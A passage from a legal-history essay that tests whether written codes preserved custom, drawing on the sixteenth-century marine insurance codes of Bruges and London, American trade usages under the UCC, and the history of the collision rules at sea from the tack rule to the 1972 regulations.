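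Governments also provided much of what the familiar story credits to merchants. *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (Kadens 2004) argues that merchants acquired special laws because ordinary medieval law forced them to seek protection, and that their customs might have failed without a public power behind them. *The Medieval Law Merchant* (Kadens 2015) adds that trading infrastructure and local governments' protection of legal rights left merchants with little need for a specialised law.

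According to Dyble, the term *lex mercatoria* appears in medieval England but not on the Continent, and English documents use it almost exclusively for special procedures, such as faster hearings. It came to mean a body of substantive rules in the seventeenth century, when English common lawyers were taking business away from the Admiralty court, whose judges had trained in Roman law. Lawyers with the same training, such as Thomas Ridley, defended their position by claiming that merchants had a transnational law of their own.

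Proving that a custom never existed is difficult, and the historian Charles Donahue called his own attempt a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof. Statutes and notaries' contracts survive in archives much better than unwritten habits, so the record probably exaggerates the share of written rules. But those who claim that merchant custom was uniform across a continent need evidence for it, and gaps in the record don't provide any. Trade did not depend on uniform rules anyway. Rossi (2025), in *Continuity, legal principles and Roman law*, remarks that few merchants ever felt they had to wait for general rules before trading.

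### Why the dispute goes on

Defenders of the law merchant usually fall back on a weaker claim. In a 1903 prize essay, the British historian William Mitchell admitted that medieval merchants had no strictly uniform system and that local variations could be far-reaching, but he maintained that the leading principles were the same everywhere. Harold Berman adopted much of this view in *Law and Revolution* (1983), calling the law merchant universal in character though not universal. Finding two ports with different rules on freight cannot refute this version, because its defenders can call the difference a detail.

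Dyble's best reply concerns a 1936 article by Philip Thayer of Harvard Law School. Thayer followed Mitchell in treating medieval differences as minor, but complained that modern national laws disagreed fundamentally, for example on whether a buyer owns goods before delivery. Thayer did not explain why only the modern differences were fundamental. If laws can count as nearly uniform despite differences this large, near-uniformity offers little help to a modern trader who wants one rule for the whole world.

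Dyble concedes to the defenders that merchants created new legal principles, some of them contrary to Roman law, and that several spread across borders. Mitchell listed insurance and the negotiability of bills of exchange among these inventions. But the process took centuries and was still going on in the sixteenth century. Because Mitchell arranged his book by topic rather than by date, readers could easily mistake a long series of inventions for a finished legal system.

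Later writers also changed what the law merchant was supposed to be independent of. The nineteenth-century German jurist Levin Goldschmidt, whom defenders and critics both often treat as the founder of the theory, wanted to distinguish commercial law from general private law. He thought city statutes were the main way merchants got the rules they wanted. Mitchell was more concerned with its independence from Roman law and English common law. In the early 1960s Clive Schmitthoff, a German-born jurist in London who wanted a trade law acceptable to both sides in the Cold War, described it as independent of territorial states. This is the least plausible version historically, and the one critics have mostly attacked. A defender who has Goldschmidt's meaning in mind can therefore read the refutations of Schmitthoff without changing their view.

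### The Spanish consuls at Bruges

Marine insurance allows a closer look at how a trade's custom became a written rule, because merchants had sold insurance long before the codes of the sixteenth century, and some of their contracts survive. One of the most detailed early codes came from the Spanish merchants in the Netherlands. Most of them lived in Antwerp, then the largest port in northern Europe, but their consulate, a self-governing body whose court wrote down Antwerp's insurance customs, sat in Bruges. Verlinden (1947), in *Código de seguros marítimos según la costumbre de Amberes*, explains that the Spanish colonies in the two cities had fought over the consulate's seat for fourteen years before the regent chose Bruges in 1565.

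The Spanish merchants met in a general assembly on 5 August 1568. The three consuls proposed a text, and a committee of five merchants examined and amended it over many meetings. The consulate's confessor, a Dominican friar, also read it. In January 1569 the royal council licensed it for printing after finding no error against the Catholic faith. The finished code had 147 articles under 20 titles, followed by five model policies. Casado Alonso (2020) identifies its rules on life insurance as the oldest known life insurance legislation in Europe.

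The consuls had the code printed in Spanish and French, and delayed it from taking effect until 1 January 1570 so that people could learn of it. Rossi and Spagano treat this as a clear case of publication speeding up the slow spread of a custom.

In the preamble, the consuls said they were writing because nobody knew the usage cited in existing policies or had ever seen it in writing. Those policies stated that the parties insured according to the usage of the street of London and the exchange of Antwerp.

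Taken literally, this is hard to believe, since merchants had been making contracts and presumably paying claims under those words for years. A narrower complaint, that people disagreed about what the words meant, is more credible. In the title on seizures by rulers, the consuls noted such a disagreement over "detention by a king or prince", which insurers customarily covered, and then specified what owners could claim. If a prince took the ship before it sailed but left the cargo alone, the cargo's owner could claim only the expense of unloading and reloading. If the prince seized the cargo after departure, the owner could hand the goods over to the insurer and claim for the whole.

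The code also brought business to the consuls who wrote it, which gave them reason to exaggerate the confusion. Spanish merchants insuring in Bruges had to name the consulate's ordinances in their policies and bring disputes to the consuls first. A merchant who broke either rule paid 1% of the sum insured for the first offense, 2% for the second and 3% for the third. The consulate's secretary registered each policy for a fee.

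It is less clear whether the code's content favoured anybody. Cargo owners had to leave a tenth of the cargo's value uninsured, up to a limit, which helped insurers by giving owners a stake in a safe voyage. But an insurer had to pay a claim before the court would hear his objections, while the owner gave security to return the money plus 20% if the claim proved false. The consuls addressed the code to merchants as both buyers and sellers of insurance, and the balance is roughly what Fon and Parisi would predict for people who change roles.

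It is harder to say how much of the code was old custom. One article clearly put practice above written law. The king had ordered ships to carry guns and voided insurance on unarmed ones, but nobody had obeyed. The consuls barred insurers from using this rule to avoid paying, at least until the king decided otherwise. Most other articles have no independent record to compare them with, so historians know the custom largely through the code itself, whose drafters claimed that nobody knew the custom. Verlinden, writing without a complete edition of Antwerp's customary insurance law, regarded the code as one of the two main sources for that law, and thought that the custom had taken fixed form only under Spanish legal influence.

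The Duke of Alba, who governed the Netherlands for Spain, banned insurance on 31 March 1569 and lifted the ban in October 1570. Rossi (2012), in *The Booke of Orders of Assurances*, reports that the king exempted the consulate, so for a while policies in the Spanish Netherlands were valid only if made under its ordinances. Foreigners could choose them too. Rossi thinks the need to get round the ban probably dictated the code's timing. But the assembly met nearly eight months before the ban, and the printing licence also came before it. The ban can explain why outsiders would use the code and perhaps why the consuls hurried to finish it, but not why they began, unless they had early news of Alba's plans.

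De Ruysscher and Puttevils, in *The Art of Compromise*, trace Antwerp's own insurance laws from these decades to bargaining among merchants, the city and the central government, so these laws, too, were not simply merchant customs that the authorities approved.

### Asking merchants what the custom was

When courts in the Low Countries had to apply an unwritten usage, they could call a *turbe*, a panel of leading merchants, and ask its members what rule they followed in transactions like the one in dispute. Rossi and Spagano date the first evidence of these panels in Antwerp to the late fifteenth century, when the city was beginning to attract traders from many regions. The panels are better evidence of confusion about custom than a code's preamble is, because the litigants who needed them were not campaigning for a code.

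The panel often had to choose between a rule invoked by the plaintiff and one invoked by the defendant. Depending on the place and period, it needed a simple majority, a larger majority or unanimity. Suppose seven merchants on a panel of twelve followed one practice and five followed another. Under simple majority, the court would record the practice of the seven as the custom and hold the other five to it from then on. The panel was effectively selecting a rule, although formally it was reporting a fact. Requiring unanimity avoided this, but the panel then risked finding no custom at all.

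Panels were expensive. In London in the 1570s, the parties gathered the evidence themselves in a procedure called the *perrera*. Each side collected as many signatures as it could from merchants who declared either that they routinely used the disputed clause or that they had never heard of it. According to an anonymous London merchant, merchants signed for a colleague because they might need his signature later, on the principle of "do for me and I will do for thee". He also reported that some signed for both sides in the same case, testifying both that the custom existed and that it did not.

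Rossi and Spagano date this account to January or February 1577, when the City was setting up a new insurance court, so its writer may have been arguing for reform. But the ordinances of the Spanish port of Bilbao had recorded the same abuse in 1560. A merchant who signed falsely risked almost nothing, since no judge could check what he did in his own business, and he earned a favour in return. Reciprocity can keep merchants honest with one another, but here it led them to deceive the court.

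### London writes a code and then departs from it

The London record is unusually good because Rossi can compare the code with policies from before and after it. Until the middle of the century the City followed Italian insurance customs, which required a policy to name the true owner of the goods. But Antwerp allowed a merchant to insure goods for "whom it may belong".

In 1558 William Algar, an English merchant in Calais, feared that the besieging French would take his goods, and had John Johnson insure them without naming Algar. The French seized the goods and the insurers refused to pay. Three arbitrators decided the case in London, and fifteen other merchants signed the decision to show their approval. The decision broke with the custom of Lombard Street, the centre of London insurance. Three of the four known policies from the 1560s used the new clause, as did eight of the sixteen from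 the 1570s and nearly all after 1580. The samples are tiny, but they show traders changing a custom in roughly twenty years without a legislator.

The transition also created disputes. A policy of 1563 used the new clause but mentioned only the customs of Lombard Street, and its insurers challenged the clause on that ground. The merchant replied by invoking the customs of Antwerp. By 1566 a cautious merchant was naming both London and Antwerp in his policy.

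Several courts competed for insurance cases, and each applied a different kind of law. Merchants began asking the Privy Council, the queen's chief advisers, to intervene. In December 1574 the Council ordered the Lord Mayor to collect and write down the City's insurance customs with the help of experienced merchants, and it had to remind him repeatedly. A first draft of about 29,000 words was ready by the end of 1576, and the merchants agreed on a shorter version around 1582.

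This sequence partly supports Rossi and Spagano's theory. Merchants were already complaining to the Council in 1573, before it ordered a code, and the market was becoming more mixed. The port records for 1575–76 list 230 Dutch merchants and 15 Italians. Guido Rossi wrote the London history and co-wrote the theory, so the two are not fully independent, but the dates come from government records. The complaints also point to another cause. Merchants petitioned because insurers ignored arbitrators' decisions and because they did not know which court to use. A single competent court might have helped them as much as a code.

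The drafters went beyond London practice, borrowing heavily from the Bruges ordinances and often preferring Dutch practice to the older Italian one. Rossi attributes this to the value of sharing rules with England's main trading partner. In the first draft they often referred to the old customs, especially to explain why they were abandoning them, but in the second they removed almost all these references. Anyone with only the final text would find it hard to tell a restated custom from a new rule.

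The new court, the Assurance Chamber, opened in 1577 with seven merchants as judges. Its fee was a penny for each pound in dispute, which probably covered little more than its expenses. The City could not forbid merchants to sue elsewhere, so it told them to put a clause in their policies accepting the court's jurisdiction.

Both the judges and the traders treated the code loosely. One of the original judges testified in a lawsuit around 1600 that the court had not been bound by the code's articles. The code required registration within four days of the first signature on a policy, and again if others signed later. None of the known policies that took more than four days to complete met this rule. A 1584 policy on a ship covered the ship's fittings, which both versions of the code excluded.

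Rossi concludes that the judges treated the code as evidence of what the custom had been when merchants wrote it down, and followed it only as long as practice had not changed. He still thinks the rules had official force, because the Privy Council said in a letter of 1601 that it had confirmed them. David Ibbetson, another historian of English law, interprets the dates and the enactment of the text differently. If the Council never enacted it, the judges were merely stating the legal position. Either way, London had a written code but lacked the acceptance that Hart thought essential.

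By 1601 the Council was complaining that insurers refused to submit to the court's judgments. Parliament rebuilt the court that year with fourteen members; eight were merchants and most of the rest were lawyers. Ibbetson (2008), in *Law and Custom*, describes this as the result of a struggle between merchants and lawyers over who would decide insurance disputes. The new court had little success, and the last trace of its work dates from the early 1660s.

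### American dealers try to agree on their customs

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute adopted in some form by every American state, revived in the twentieth century the idea that merchants already have the rules and judges need only find them. Its chief drafter, Karl Llewellyn, wanted sales law to follow commercial practice, and under the Code courts use trade usage to interpret contracts and fill their gaps. One of Llewellyn's early drafts would have sent questions of commercial practice to a panel of merchants, much like a *turbe*, but the final Code left the job of finding the usage to ordinary judges and juries.

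Lisa Bernstein, a law professor, has spent much of her career testing whether trade usages exist. *The Questionable Empirical Basis of Article 2's Incorporation Strategy* (1999) examines the records of debates at American trade associations that tried to write down their customs in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. These associations represented dealers in hay, grain, textiles and silk. Bernstein reasoned that if a trade had a settled national usage, its leading members should have been able to say what it was.

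Bernstein found that dealers disagreed about the meaning of common terms and about ordinary matters of performance, and that practices varied from one market to another. The trade associations therefore had to choose or negotiate a rule. She concluded that the kind of usages the Uniform Commercial Code relies on may not consistently exist, even in fairly close-knit trades. Those that did exist were often local or too vague to decide a case.

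This evidence is biased toward disagreement, because people do not debate what they agree on and an association is most likely to start writing rules where there is trouble. Four trades are also a small sample, and Bernstein called the study preliminary. Dealers in the same town may have shared a practice even when a national convention disagreed, and the Code accepts such local usages. Still, the evidence undermines the assumption that a recognisable trade must have a recognisable set of customs.

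In an earlier study (1996), Bernstein examined the private arbitration system of the National Grain and Feed Association. Its arbitrators were trade experts, as well placed as anyone to apply unwritten usage reliably, but they relied mainly on the contract and the association's written trade rules and were unwilling to let usage override either.

Bernstein explains this by separating two sets of norms. While a relationship is going well, a seller may accept late payment or replace a load of doubtful quality without argument, because he wants the next order. When the relationship is ending, he may want the exact terms of the contract enforced. A court that sees years of late payment and rules that late payment is the usage turns a favour into an obligation. Sellers who foresee this have a reason to stop granting the favour, and if they do, the court will have changed the practice it meant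 to follow.

*Custom in the Courts* (2015) examines how parties proved usage in reported decisions under the Code. Bernstein found that in most cases they relied on their own testimony or that of their employees, whereas the London signature-gatherers had to find people outside their own firms. Few parties called outside experts, and almost none offered systematic evidence of how often traders followed the supposed usage.

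Reported decisions are not a random sample either, because parties usually settle when the usage is obvious, so the courts see mostly doubtful ones. The findings are therefore better evidence of how judges treat contested usages than of how many clear ones exist. But contested usages are the ones that need a legal test, and Bernstein (2018), in *The Myth of Trade Usages*, returns to whether courts can find them with reasonable accuracy at a reasonable cost.

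Gillette (2004) describes a choice between giving words their plain meaning, regardless of context, and incorporating commercial custom, as the Uniform Commercial Code does. The grain arbitrators were closer to the first approach, although they had detailed trade rules to fall back on, which ordinary courts usually lack.

### When a recorded usage stops changing

Clayton Gillette warned in *Harmony and Stasis in Trade Usages for International Sales* (1999) that even when a court finds the right usage, enforcing it may keep it from developing further. Custom changes when some traders depart from it and others copy them. Once tribunals read the old usage into every contract, a trader who departs from it risks losing a lawsuit.

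An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. A usage gives buyers ten days to reject defective goods, but one buyer and seller would together gain $50 a deal by settling everything in two days. Suppose they just start doing so, and one deal in 20 ends before a tribunal that applies the ten-day rule, at a loss of $2,000 to whoever relied on the new practice. The expected loss is $100 a deal, which exceeds the gain, so they will keep to the old usage. A written clause costing $20 would solve their problem. The usage is therefore most likely to stay unchanged where change would have come through conduct alone, which is how customs are supposed to form.

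The Bruges consuls made such freezing more likely by requiring any merchant who wanted an unusual condition in his policy to show it to them. The secretary could add it only if they thought it just. In London, where the judges did not feel bound by the text, policies had departed from it within about two years. That kept practice flexible but left merchants uncertain about which rules the court would apply. Trade associations such as the grain dealers' have found a middle way, in which members amend the written rules from time to time and arbitrators apply the version in force.

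### The six questions

The universal law merchant fails on the first of the six questions, because nobody has produced good evidence that the practice states supposedly absorbed ever existed. The later trade codes do better, though unevenly.

| | Bruges, 1570 | London, about 1582 | American trade rules, about 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Was there a prior practice?** | Yes, but merchants disputed what its clauses meant | Yes, and surviving policies confirm it | Sometimes, often only within one market |
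| **How many rivals?** | Several, brought by merchants from different regions | Chiefly an Italian and a Dutch practice | Many, varying by market |
| **Who wrote the rule?** | Consuls and merchants of one nation | City merchants, under pressure from the Privy Council | Dealers' associations |
| **Did the text keep the practice?** | Partly, but there is little to compare it with | In part, with much borrowed from Bruges | Often it selected a rule or struck a compromise |
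| **What enforced it?** | Fines, void policies and the consuls' court | A merchants' court that insurers learned to defy | Arbitration, backed by the threat of expulsion |
| **What happened afterwards?** | It became the main foreign source for London's code | Traders departed from it, and Parliament rebuilt the court | In grain, members kept amending the rules and arbitrators applied them |

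## Collision rules at sea

A captain who met an unknown ship had only minutes to guess what it would do, so he needed a rule that the other captain already knew. He could not hire a broker who knew the custom, as a merchant in a foreign port could. Lawyers have long held that seamen supplied such rules. Harley, in *The Collision Regulations 1972*, describes the rules as "founded on the customary practice of seafarers". Albro, in *The Steering and Sailing Rules for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (1893), traces the code of his day to rules that seamen had established and the English Admiralty Court had applied. The surviving texts largely support this view for sailing ships, but much less for steamers.

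### Sailing ships and the tack rule

Medieval sea law dealt more with who paid for a collision than with how to avoid one. Under the Laws of Oleron, from about 1150, both ships shared the damage from an accident equally, so that nobody would gain by leaving an old ship in the way of a better one. Kemp's 1973 thesis, *Factors in the Prevention of Collisions at Sea*, describes an early practice in the English navy of junior officers giving way to senior ones. Officers were inclined to do this anyway, and the junior usually had the smaller and more maneuverable ship. Merchant captains, however, had no common order of rank to determine who should give way.

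Instructions that the navy issued before 1780, which some writers credit to Lord Howe, replaced seniority with a rule based on the wind. A sailing ship cannot head straight into the wind, so she zigzags towards it. She is on the starboard tack when the wind comes over her right side and on the port (or larboard) tack when it comes over her left. Suppose the wind is from the north. One ship heads north-west on the starboard tack, and another, to the west of her, heads north-east on the port tack, so that their paths cross. The ship on the port tack had to turn away from the wind and pass behind the other, which held her course.

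Kemp thinks seamen had probably followed this rule for some time before anyone wrote it down, but the naval instructions are the earliest record he gives. In 1808 Richard Hall Gower called it universal among seamen, and blamed some accidents on "the occasional imperiousness of men of war who pay not for damage". Merchant captains could have learned the rule from the navy in the roughly thirty years between the two texts. But Gower's complaint shows that they followed it without any statute, while some naval officers ignored it despite their orders. The navy's text therefore probably restated merchant custom and replaced the navy's own custom.

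Seamen seem to have managed for a long time with this one rule. Kemp suggests that ships on opposite tacks approached each other fastest and neither could manoeuvre more easily, so somebody had to choose arbitrarily which would give way. In other encounters one ship usually had more freedom to turn, and seamen expected her to use it. The Admiralty Court likewise held in 1828 that a ship sailing with the wind should normally pass downwind of one working against it. Albro adds that American courts adopted the English seamen's rules at independence.

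### Steamers had no settled custom

The tack rule worked because both captains could see where the wind came from. Steamers had no tacks to compare, since they could steer any course in any wind. Captains on the Mersey and the Thames used the river banks as a reference instead, but in opposite ways.

In 1831 a Commons committee recommended that two steamers that came unexpectedly close and "stem on" should both turn to port. According to Kemp, this was consistent with the river rules of the time. In 1836 the pilotage commissioners complained, in a report reproduced by Irish Waterways History, that nobody had adopted the committee's proposals while accidents kept increasing, and they recommended keeping to starboard instead. The two official inquiries favoured opposite sides five years apart, which suggests that steamers had no settled practice.

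In 1839 the navy ordered its steamers to pass each other port side to port side. A year later Trinity House listed as a recognised rule that two sailing ships with the wind behind them or abeam should each turn to starboard and so pass port to port. It reasoned that a steamer is like a sailing ship with a fair wind, so two steamers should do the same.

Vice-Admiral Colomb, the most persistent critic of the steamers' rule, later objected that neither the British nor the French navy had known this sailing rule in 1840, and Kemp finds some justification for this. If Colomb was right, Trinity House based the steamers' rule on a custom that did not exist. That would fit Bahr's finding that the steering rules contradicted established practice.

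Trinity House also said that the Admiralty had already adopted its rule, but the naval order prescribed only the result, while Trinity House prescribed the manoeuvre. Each steamer had to put her helm, meaning the tiller, to port, which turned the ship to starboard. Seamen called this the larboard helm or port helm rule. The courts then accepted the Trinity House rules as authoritative evidence of seamen's ordinary practice, so a doubtful account of custom carried legal weight six years before Parliament acted.

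Official instructions for ships that met in open water changed repeatedly over the next two decades.

| Text | Two steamers | Two sailing ships |
|---|---|---|
| **Commons committee, 1831** | Both turn to port if "stem on" | Not covered |
| **Royal Navy, 1839** | Pass port to port | Tack rule |
| **Trinity House, 1840** | Both turn to starboard | Tack rule, but both turn to starboard if neither is working against the wind |
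| **Act of 1846** | Pass port to port where safe | Not covered |
| **Acts of 1851 and 1854** | Both turn to starboard | Both turn to starboard |
| **Code of 1863** | Both turn to starboard if end-on; if crossing, one gives way | Tack rule, but both turn to starboard if end-on |

### How the larboard helm rule caused collisions

Suppose steamer A is heading north and steamer B is heading south, both at 10 knots. They are two nautical miles apart, and B's track lies a quarter of a mile east of A's. Each captain has the other ship on his starboard side. If neither changes course or speed, they will pass starboard to starboard in six minutes.

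B's captain thinks this is too close, so he obeys the rule and turns 14 degrees to starboard, which takes him across A's path. If A's captain sees no danger and holds his course, the ships collide about six minutes later. If both captains turn, but only by about 7 degrees, they also collide. If both turn by 14 degrees, they pass port to port a quarter of a mile apart, which is no better than if they had done nothing.

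Under the rule, a court would have blamed A for failing to turn. A Captain Drew explained the problem to another Commons committee in 1860. One captain sees danger and turns, his turn brings the ships together, and everybody takes the accident as proof that the danger was real. In Kemp's second example, ships travelling at 10 and 15 knots are on course to collide in half an hour. Both turn to starboard, as the rule requires, and collide after a quarter of an hour instead.

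The larboard helm rule differed from the older tack rule in two ways. It required both ships to act, so the captains could cancel out each other's efforts, whereas under the tack rule one ship acted and the other held her course. It also applied only if there was a "risk of collision", which each captain judged for himself, while the tack rule depended on something both captains could see. The problem between two steamers was still almost entirely one of coordination, but a written rule can coordinate two captains only if both know that it applies.

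In 1851 Parliament extended the rule to sailing ships, possibly by mistake. The magazine *Naval Science* later complained that "a chance sentence abolished the existing law for sailing vessels". The new manoeuvre was itself dangerous for some of them. Albro explains that a ship sailing close to the wind on the starboard tack would turn her bow into the wind and go out of control. The courts limited the damage by holding that the old tack rule still applied to sailing ships crossing at a wide angle. They could not do the same for steamers, which had no older rule to apply.

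The larboard helm rule thus replaced a real custom among sailing ships. Among steamers it mostly filled a gap, though it displaced whatever local habits captains had.

Legal penalties made the rule's faults worse. The courts severely censured any captain who had not put his helm to port, which turned the ship to starboard, before a collision. Captains therefore tended to turn to starboard in every encounter, even when the turn was unsafe, because they would at least be "in the right" if they hit something.

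### The code of 1863

The Commons committee of 1860 called the rule of the road "most unsatisfactory". The French government proposed an international conference, but the British preferred to reach an understanding first. The Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for shipping, drafted a new code and sent it to Paris in May 1861. The draft left crossing steamers to the judgement of their captains. The French replied in September with a rule that the steamer with the other on her starboard side must keep out of the way. The British accepted it, Parliament passed the code in 1862, and it came into force in June 1863.

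The French rule, which Kemp calls completely new, gives the same result as the tack rule in the north-wind example. The ship heading north-east has the other on her starboard side, so she gives way. The rule for steamers used the ship's heading instead of the wind, but it restored the older division of duties, under which one ship acts and the other holds her course.

The drafters kept the larboard helm rule for ships meeting end-on or nearly so. Two such ships see each other in the same way, so a rule based on bearings has to give both the same instruction. Captains still had to agree on what "nearly" meant. After a disastrous collision between the steamers *Amazon* and *Osprey* in 1867, an Order in Council of 1868 explained at length that the rule did not apply to ships that would pass clear if both held their courses. The rule stopped applying to sailing ships altogether in 1880. Power-driven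 vessels still follow it when they meet end-on, under Rule 14 of the present regulations.

More than thirty maritime states had adopted the code by the end of 1864. To join, a foreign government only had to say that it was willing. A British Order in Council then applied the rules to that country's ships on the high seas, and British courts treated those ships as if they were British. The United States passed a similar law in 1864. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, this was the first set of collision rules it shared with other countries. Before that, American cities and states had written conflicting local rules.

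The code later became custom itself. In 1867 the American schooner *Berkshire* and the British steamer *Scotia* collided. According to Albro, the US Supreme Court held that the British rules had become part of the maritime law of nations. Governments had written the rules first, and once they were generally accepted, a court had grounds to apply them beyond any one country's statute.

### Lights

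Steering rules are of little use at night unless captains can tell which way the other ship is heading. The commissioners of 1836 had proposed three lights on a yard, arranged to show whether a steamer was going up or down the river. In 1848 the Admiralty chose instead a green light on the starboard side, a red light on the port side and a white light at the masthead. The white light restated existing practice, since steamers already carried it. The coloured lights replaced a practice that did not show a ship's heading. A captain who saw both colours ahead now knew that the other ship was coming straight at him.

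In the United States the duty to carry a light began as custom. Before 1838 no statute required one, but admiralty courts drew on the practice of pilots and generally blamed the unlit ship when it collided with a lit one. In 1838 Congress required steamboats running at night to carry lights, without specifying colour, brightness or position. It added green and red lights in 1849. Custom had already established that ships should show a light, but officials chose the colours, which worked only because everybody used the same ones.

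### The *Princess Alice*

The drafters of 1863 were so anxious to start afresh that they also dropped the rule requiring steamers to keep to the starboard side of rivers and narrow channels, which Kemp considers to have been perfectly satisfactory. On 3 September 1878 the paddle steamer *Princess Alice* was returning up the Thames to London with about 700 passengers when she met the *Bywell Castle*, a coal ship heading downstream empty, at a sharp bend. The *Bywell Castle* struck her just ahead of the starboard paddle box. The *Princess Alice* sank in about four minutes, and around 600 people died.

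In his later article on the disaster, Kemp reconstructs what each captain did. They saw each other's lights from about a mile away, some four minutes before the collision. Captain Harrison of the *Bywell Castle* had been in midstream and turned to starboard, towards the south shore, as the repealed rule would have required. Captain Grinsted of the *Princess Alice* turned to port, also towards the south shore. He was going against the tide, and captains doing so customarily kept out of the main stream. He was probably already on the south side and meant to stay in the slacker water on the inside of the bend.

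Grinsted probably expected to pass starboard to starboard, with each ship showing the other its green light. Thomas Gray, a Board of Trade official, had told captains in a popular rhyme that this was safe: "Green to green or red to red, Perfect safety, go ahead." About a quarter of a million copies of his verses sold or circulated. Grinsted died in the collision, so his reasons can only be inferred.

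River practice did not settle who was right. Ships going upstream normally gave way to ships coming down, so Grinsted had the duty to give way, but the habit of avoiding the tide led him to the side that Harrison chose. The starboard rule had been in writing for 23 years before its repeal and had matched an earlier Thames rule, but 15 years after the repeal a captain on the river could not rely on it.

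The starboard rule came back into force in September 1880, along with optional whistle signals for a steamer to show another ship which way it was turning. A joint committee of the Admiralty, the Board of Trade and Trinity House had recommended both changes in 1876, before the disaster, so the disaster did not prompt them. Kemp thinks Grinsted might have decided differently if the government had acted sooner, and that the starboard rule has worked well ever since.

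### The ordinary practice of seamen

The code had no rule for narrow channels, so the captains had to rely on a general clause at the end, Article 20. Under it, nothing in the rules excused an owner, master or crew who neglected lights, signals, a proper lookout, or any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" or the special circumstances of the case might require. The Otago Provincial Gazette in New Zealand printed the article in May 1863, in *Maritime Navigation Regulations*.

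The clause survives almost word for word in Rule 2(a) of the 1972 regulations. The main change is that a general reference to neglect of the rules replaces the list of lights, signals and lookout. Harley approves of combining the clause with the one on departing from the rules in an emergency, and of moving both to a prominent place near the beginning.

Under this clause, custom can add to a captain's duties but not reduce them. A captain who obeyed every specific rule may still be at fault if he left out a precaution that good seamen would have taken. But he cannot defend a breach by showing that other captains do the same. Albro cites an American decision refusing to recognise any practice inconsistent with the regulations. Another article did let a captain depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, but he had to show necessity, not custom. The grain arbitrators similarly would not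 let trade usage override the written trade rules.

The clause depends on a practice clear enough to follow. The Thames in 1878 had several conflicting practices. The clause worked better where seamen agreed. For example, they had long kept clear of boats that were fishing, but the regulations of 1897 required only sailing ships to do this, and only for fishing boats under sail. Admiralty Court decisions covered the remaining cases until regulations that took effect in 1954 extended the duty to all vessels.

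Skippers could also change the code by breaking it, at their own risk. From 1885 the rules prescribed a three-coloured lantern for trawlers. American skippers found that it did not show their heading accurately enough, so they broke the rules by carrying ordinary sidelights as well. In 1960 an international conference made this practice the rule. The code did not freeze the trawlermen's practice in the way Gillette feared for trade usages, partly because the extra lights made them safer even before anyone else approved.

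### From Washington to 1972

The United States called the first international conference on the rules, which met in Washington in October 1889. The ship with the right of way already had to keep its course. The conference's most disputed change required it to keep its speed too, so that the other captain could pass behind it with more confidence. The German delegate, Sieveking, suggested asking practical mariners what they thought. The other delegates, most of them administrators, went ahead without asking them.

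The new rule risked collisions because the ship with the right of way would hold its course even if the other ship failed to give way. An American delegate proposed that it should then take action itself, but every other delegation voted against him. A British committee put almost the same wording back as a note, which became part of the regulations in 1897.

Shipowners and seamen protested at a large meeting in Liverpool in 1895. One of the speakers, the MP Thomas Gibson-Bowles, had earlier summed up the Board of Trade's attitude as "Everyone has been considered except the practical men, and we don't care about them." The protesters predicted that compulsory whistle signals and new fog signals would cause chaos. The Board of Trade went ahead anyway, and the chaos never came, partly because there were fewer and fewer sailing ships to sound the fog signals and partly because seamen went on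 treating the whistle signals as largely optional. The whistle rule, which every country had accepted, therefore did not greatly change what seamen did.

The regulations bound even warships like the imperious men of war Gower described, which had once ignored custom with impunity. In its 1890 act adopting the Washington rules, the U.S. Congress applied them to "all public and private vessels of the United States" on the high seas.

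A conference in Brussels in 1910 dealt mainly with how to assign fault and damages after a collision. According to Kemp, it also made the steering rules truly international for the first time, while leaving them almost unchanged. International agreement then made the rules harder to revise. Conferences in 1914 and 1929 both agreed that larger steamers must carry a second white masthead light, which shows more clearly where a ship is heading, but the light became compulsory only in 1954. By then British delegates were opposing most changes because seamen regarded the rules as gospel.

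Radar created a problem similar to the one steam had. The crossing rule requires a captain to know roughly which way the other ship is heading, and a radar echo in fog did not show this directly. Ships that would have passed safely turned and hit each other, and people began to call these accidents radar-assisted collisions. The 1960 conference limited the steering rules to ships that could see each other by eye, and added an annex of advice on radar.

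The regulations agreed in London in 1972 came into force on 15 July 1977. Harley finds that they rearranged the code and added rules for larger ships and new technology, but left the general rule of the road alone. They also recognised traffic separation schemes, which divide busy waters into one-way lanes marked on charts. The first lanes in the Dover Strait dated from 1967. Such lanes reduce end-on meetings, the one case where both ships must still turn to starboard.

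### Did the rules reduce collisions?

No available figures show the effect of codification separately from other causes. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that accidents destroyed 1,070 vessels on American rivers between 1810 and 1850, but only 45 sank or broke up because of collisions. Fires and boiler explosions accounted for many of the rest. These figures end before the first federal rules on how steamboats should pass each other, and no comparable series covers the years afterwards. In Britain, steering rules, lights, better ships and a great increase in steam traffic all came within a few decades, so even a complete count of collisions would be hard to interpret.

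Kemp counts 1,483 ships of over 500 tons lost or damaged in collisions in 1970. To judge whether such a figure is high, he calculates how often ships would collide if they moved at random, like molecules in a gas, and never tried to avoid each other. In an area of about 400 square miles in the Dover Strait, with an average of 24 ships present and moving at 12.5 knots, there would be about 5,000 collisions a year. The actual number around 1971 was about four collisions a year.

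We cannot safely credit most of this difference to the written rules. Kemp points out that pedestrians crossing a crowded station achieve a similar improvement over random movement without formal rules. People avoid collisions when they can see one another, and rules are only one of the things that help them. His calculation better supports one-way lanes. If ships' headings differ by no more than 30 degrees, the expected number of collisions falls to 32% of the random figure, even if no ship steers to avoid another.

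### Custom or a new design

The case for custom rests mainly on the tack rule. It predated any statute and survived an Act of Parliament that abolished it, because judges still had an older rule to apply. Sailing vessels follow a version of it today. The duty to keep clear of fishing boats also came from seamen, and the whistle signals came from American pilots. But these are mostly rules for sailing ships, or additions to a system that others had designed.

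For steamers, officials chose the coloured lights, the larboard helm rule and the crossing rule. Seamen could not simply apply their old rule to steamers, because it used the wind as a common reference and steamers did not depend on the wind. They might in time have settled on a new rule themselves, but steamers from different rivers were already meeting in the same waters with contradictory habits. Their accidents prompted official complaints in 1831 and 1836, before anyone imposed a national rule. Rossi and Spagano would expect this order of events, although it fits an explanation based on the recent mixing of traffic better than one based on the number of ships.

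The growth of the code also fits Zdybel's claim that designed rules can be more complex than customs. Seamen had relied on roughly one rule and a good deal of judgement, while the 1863 code had 20 articles and the 1897 code had 31. But steamships and sailing ships now shared the sea, which would have required more rules whoever made them.

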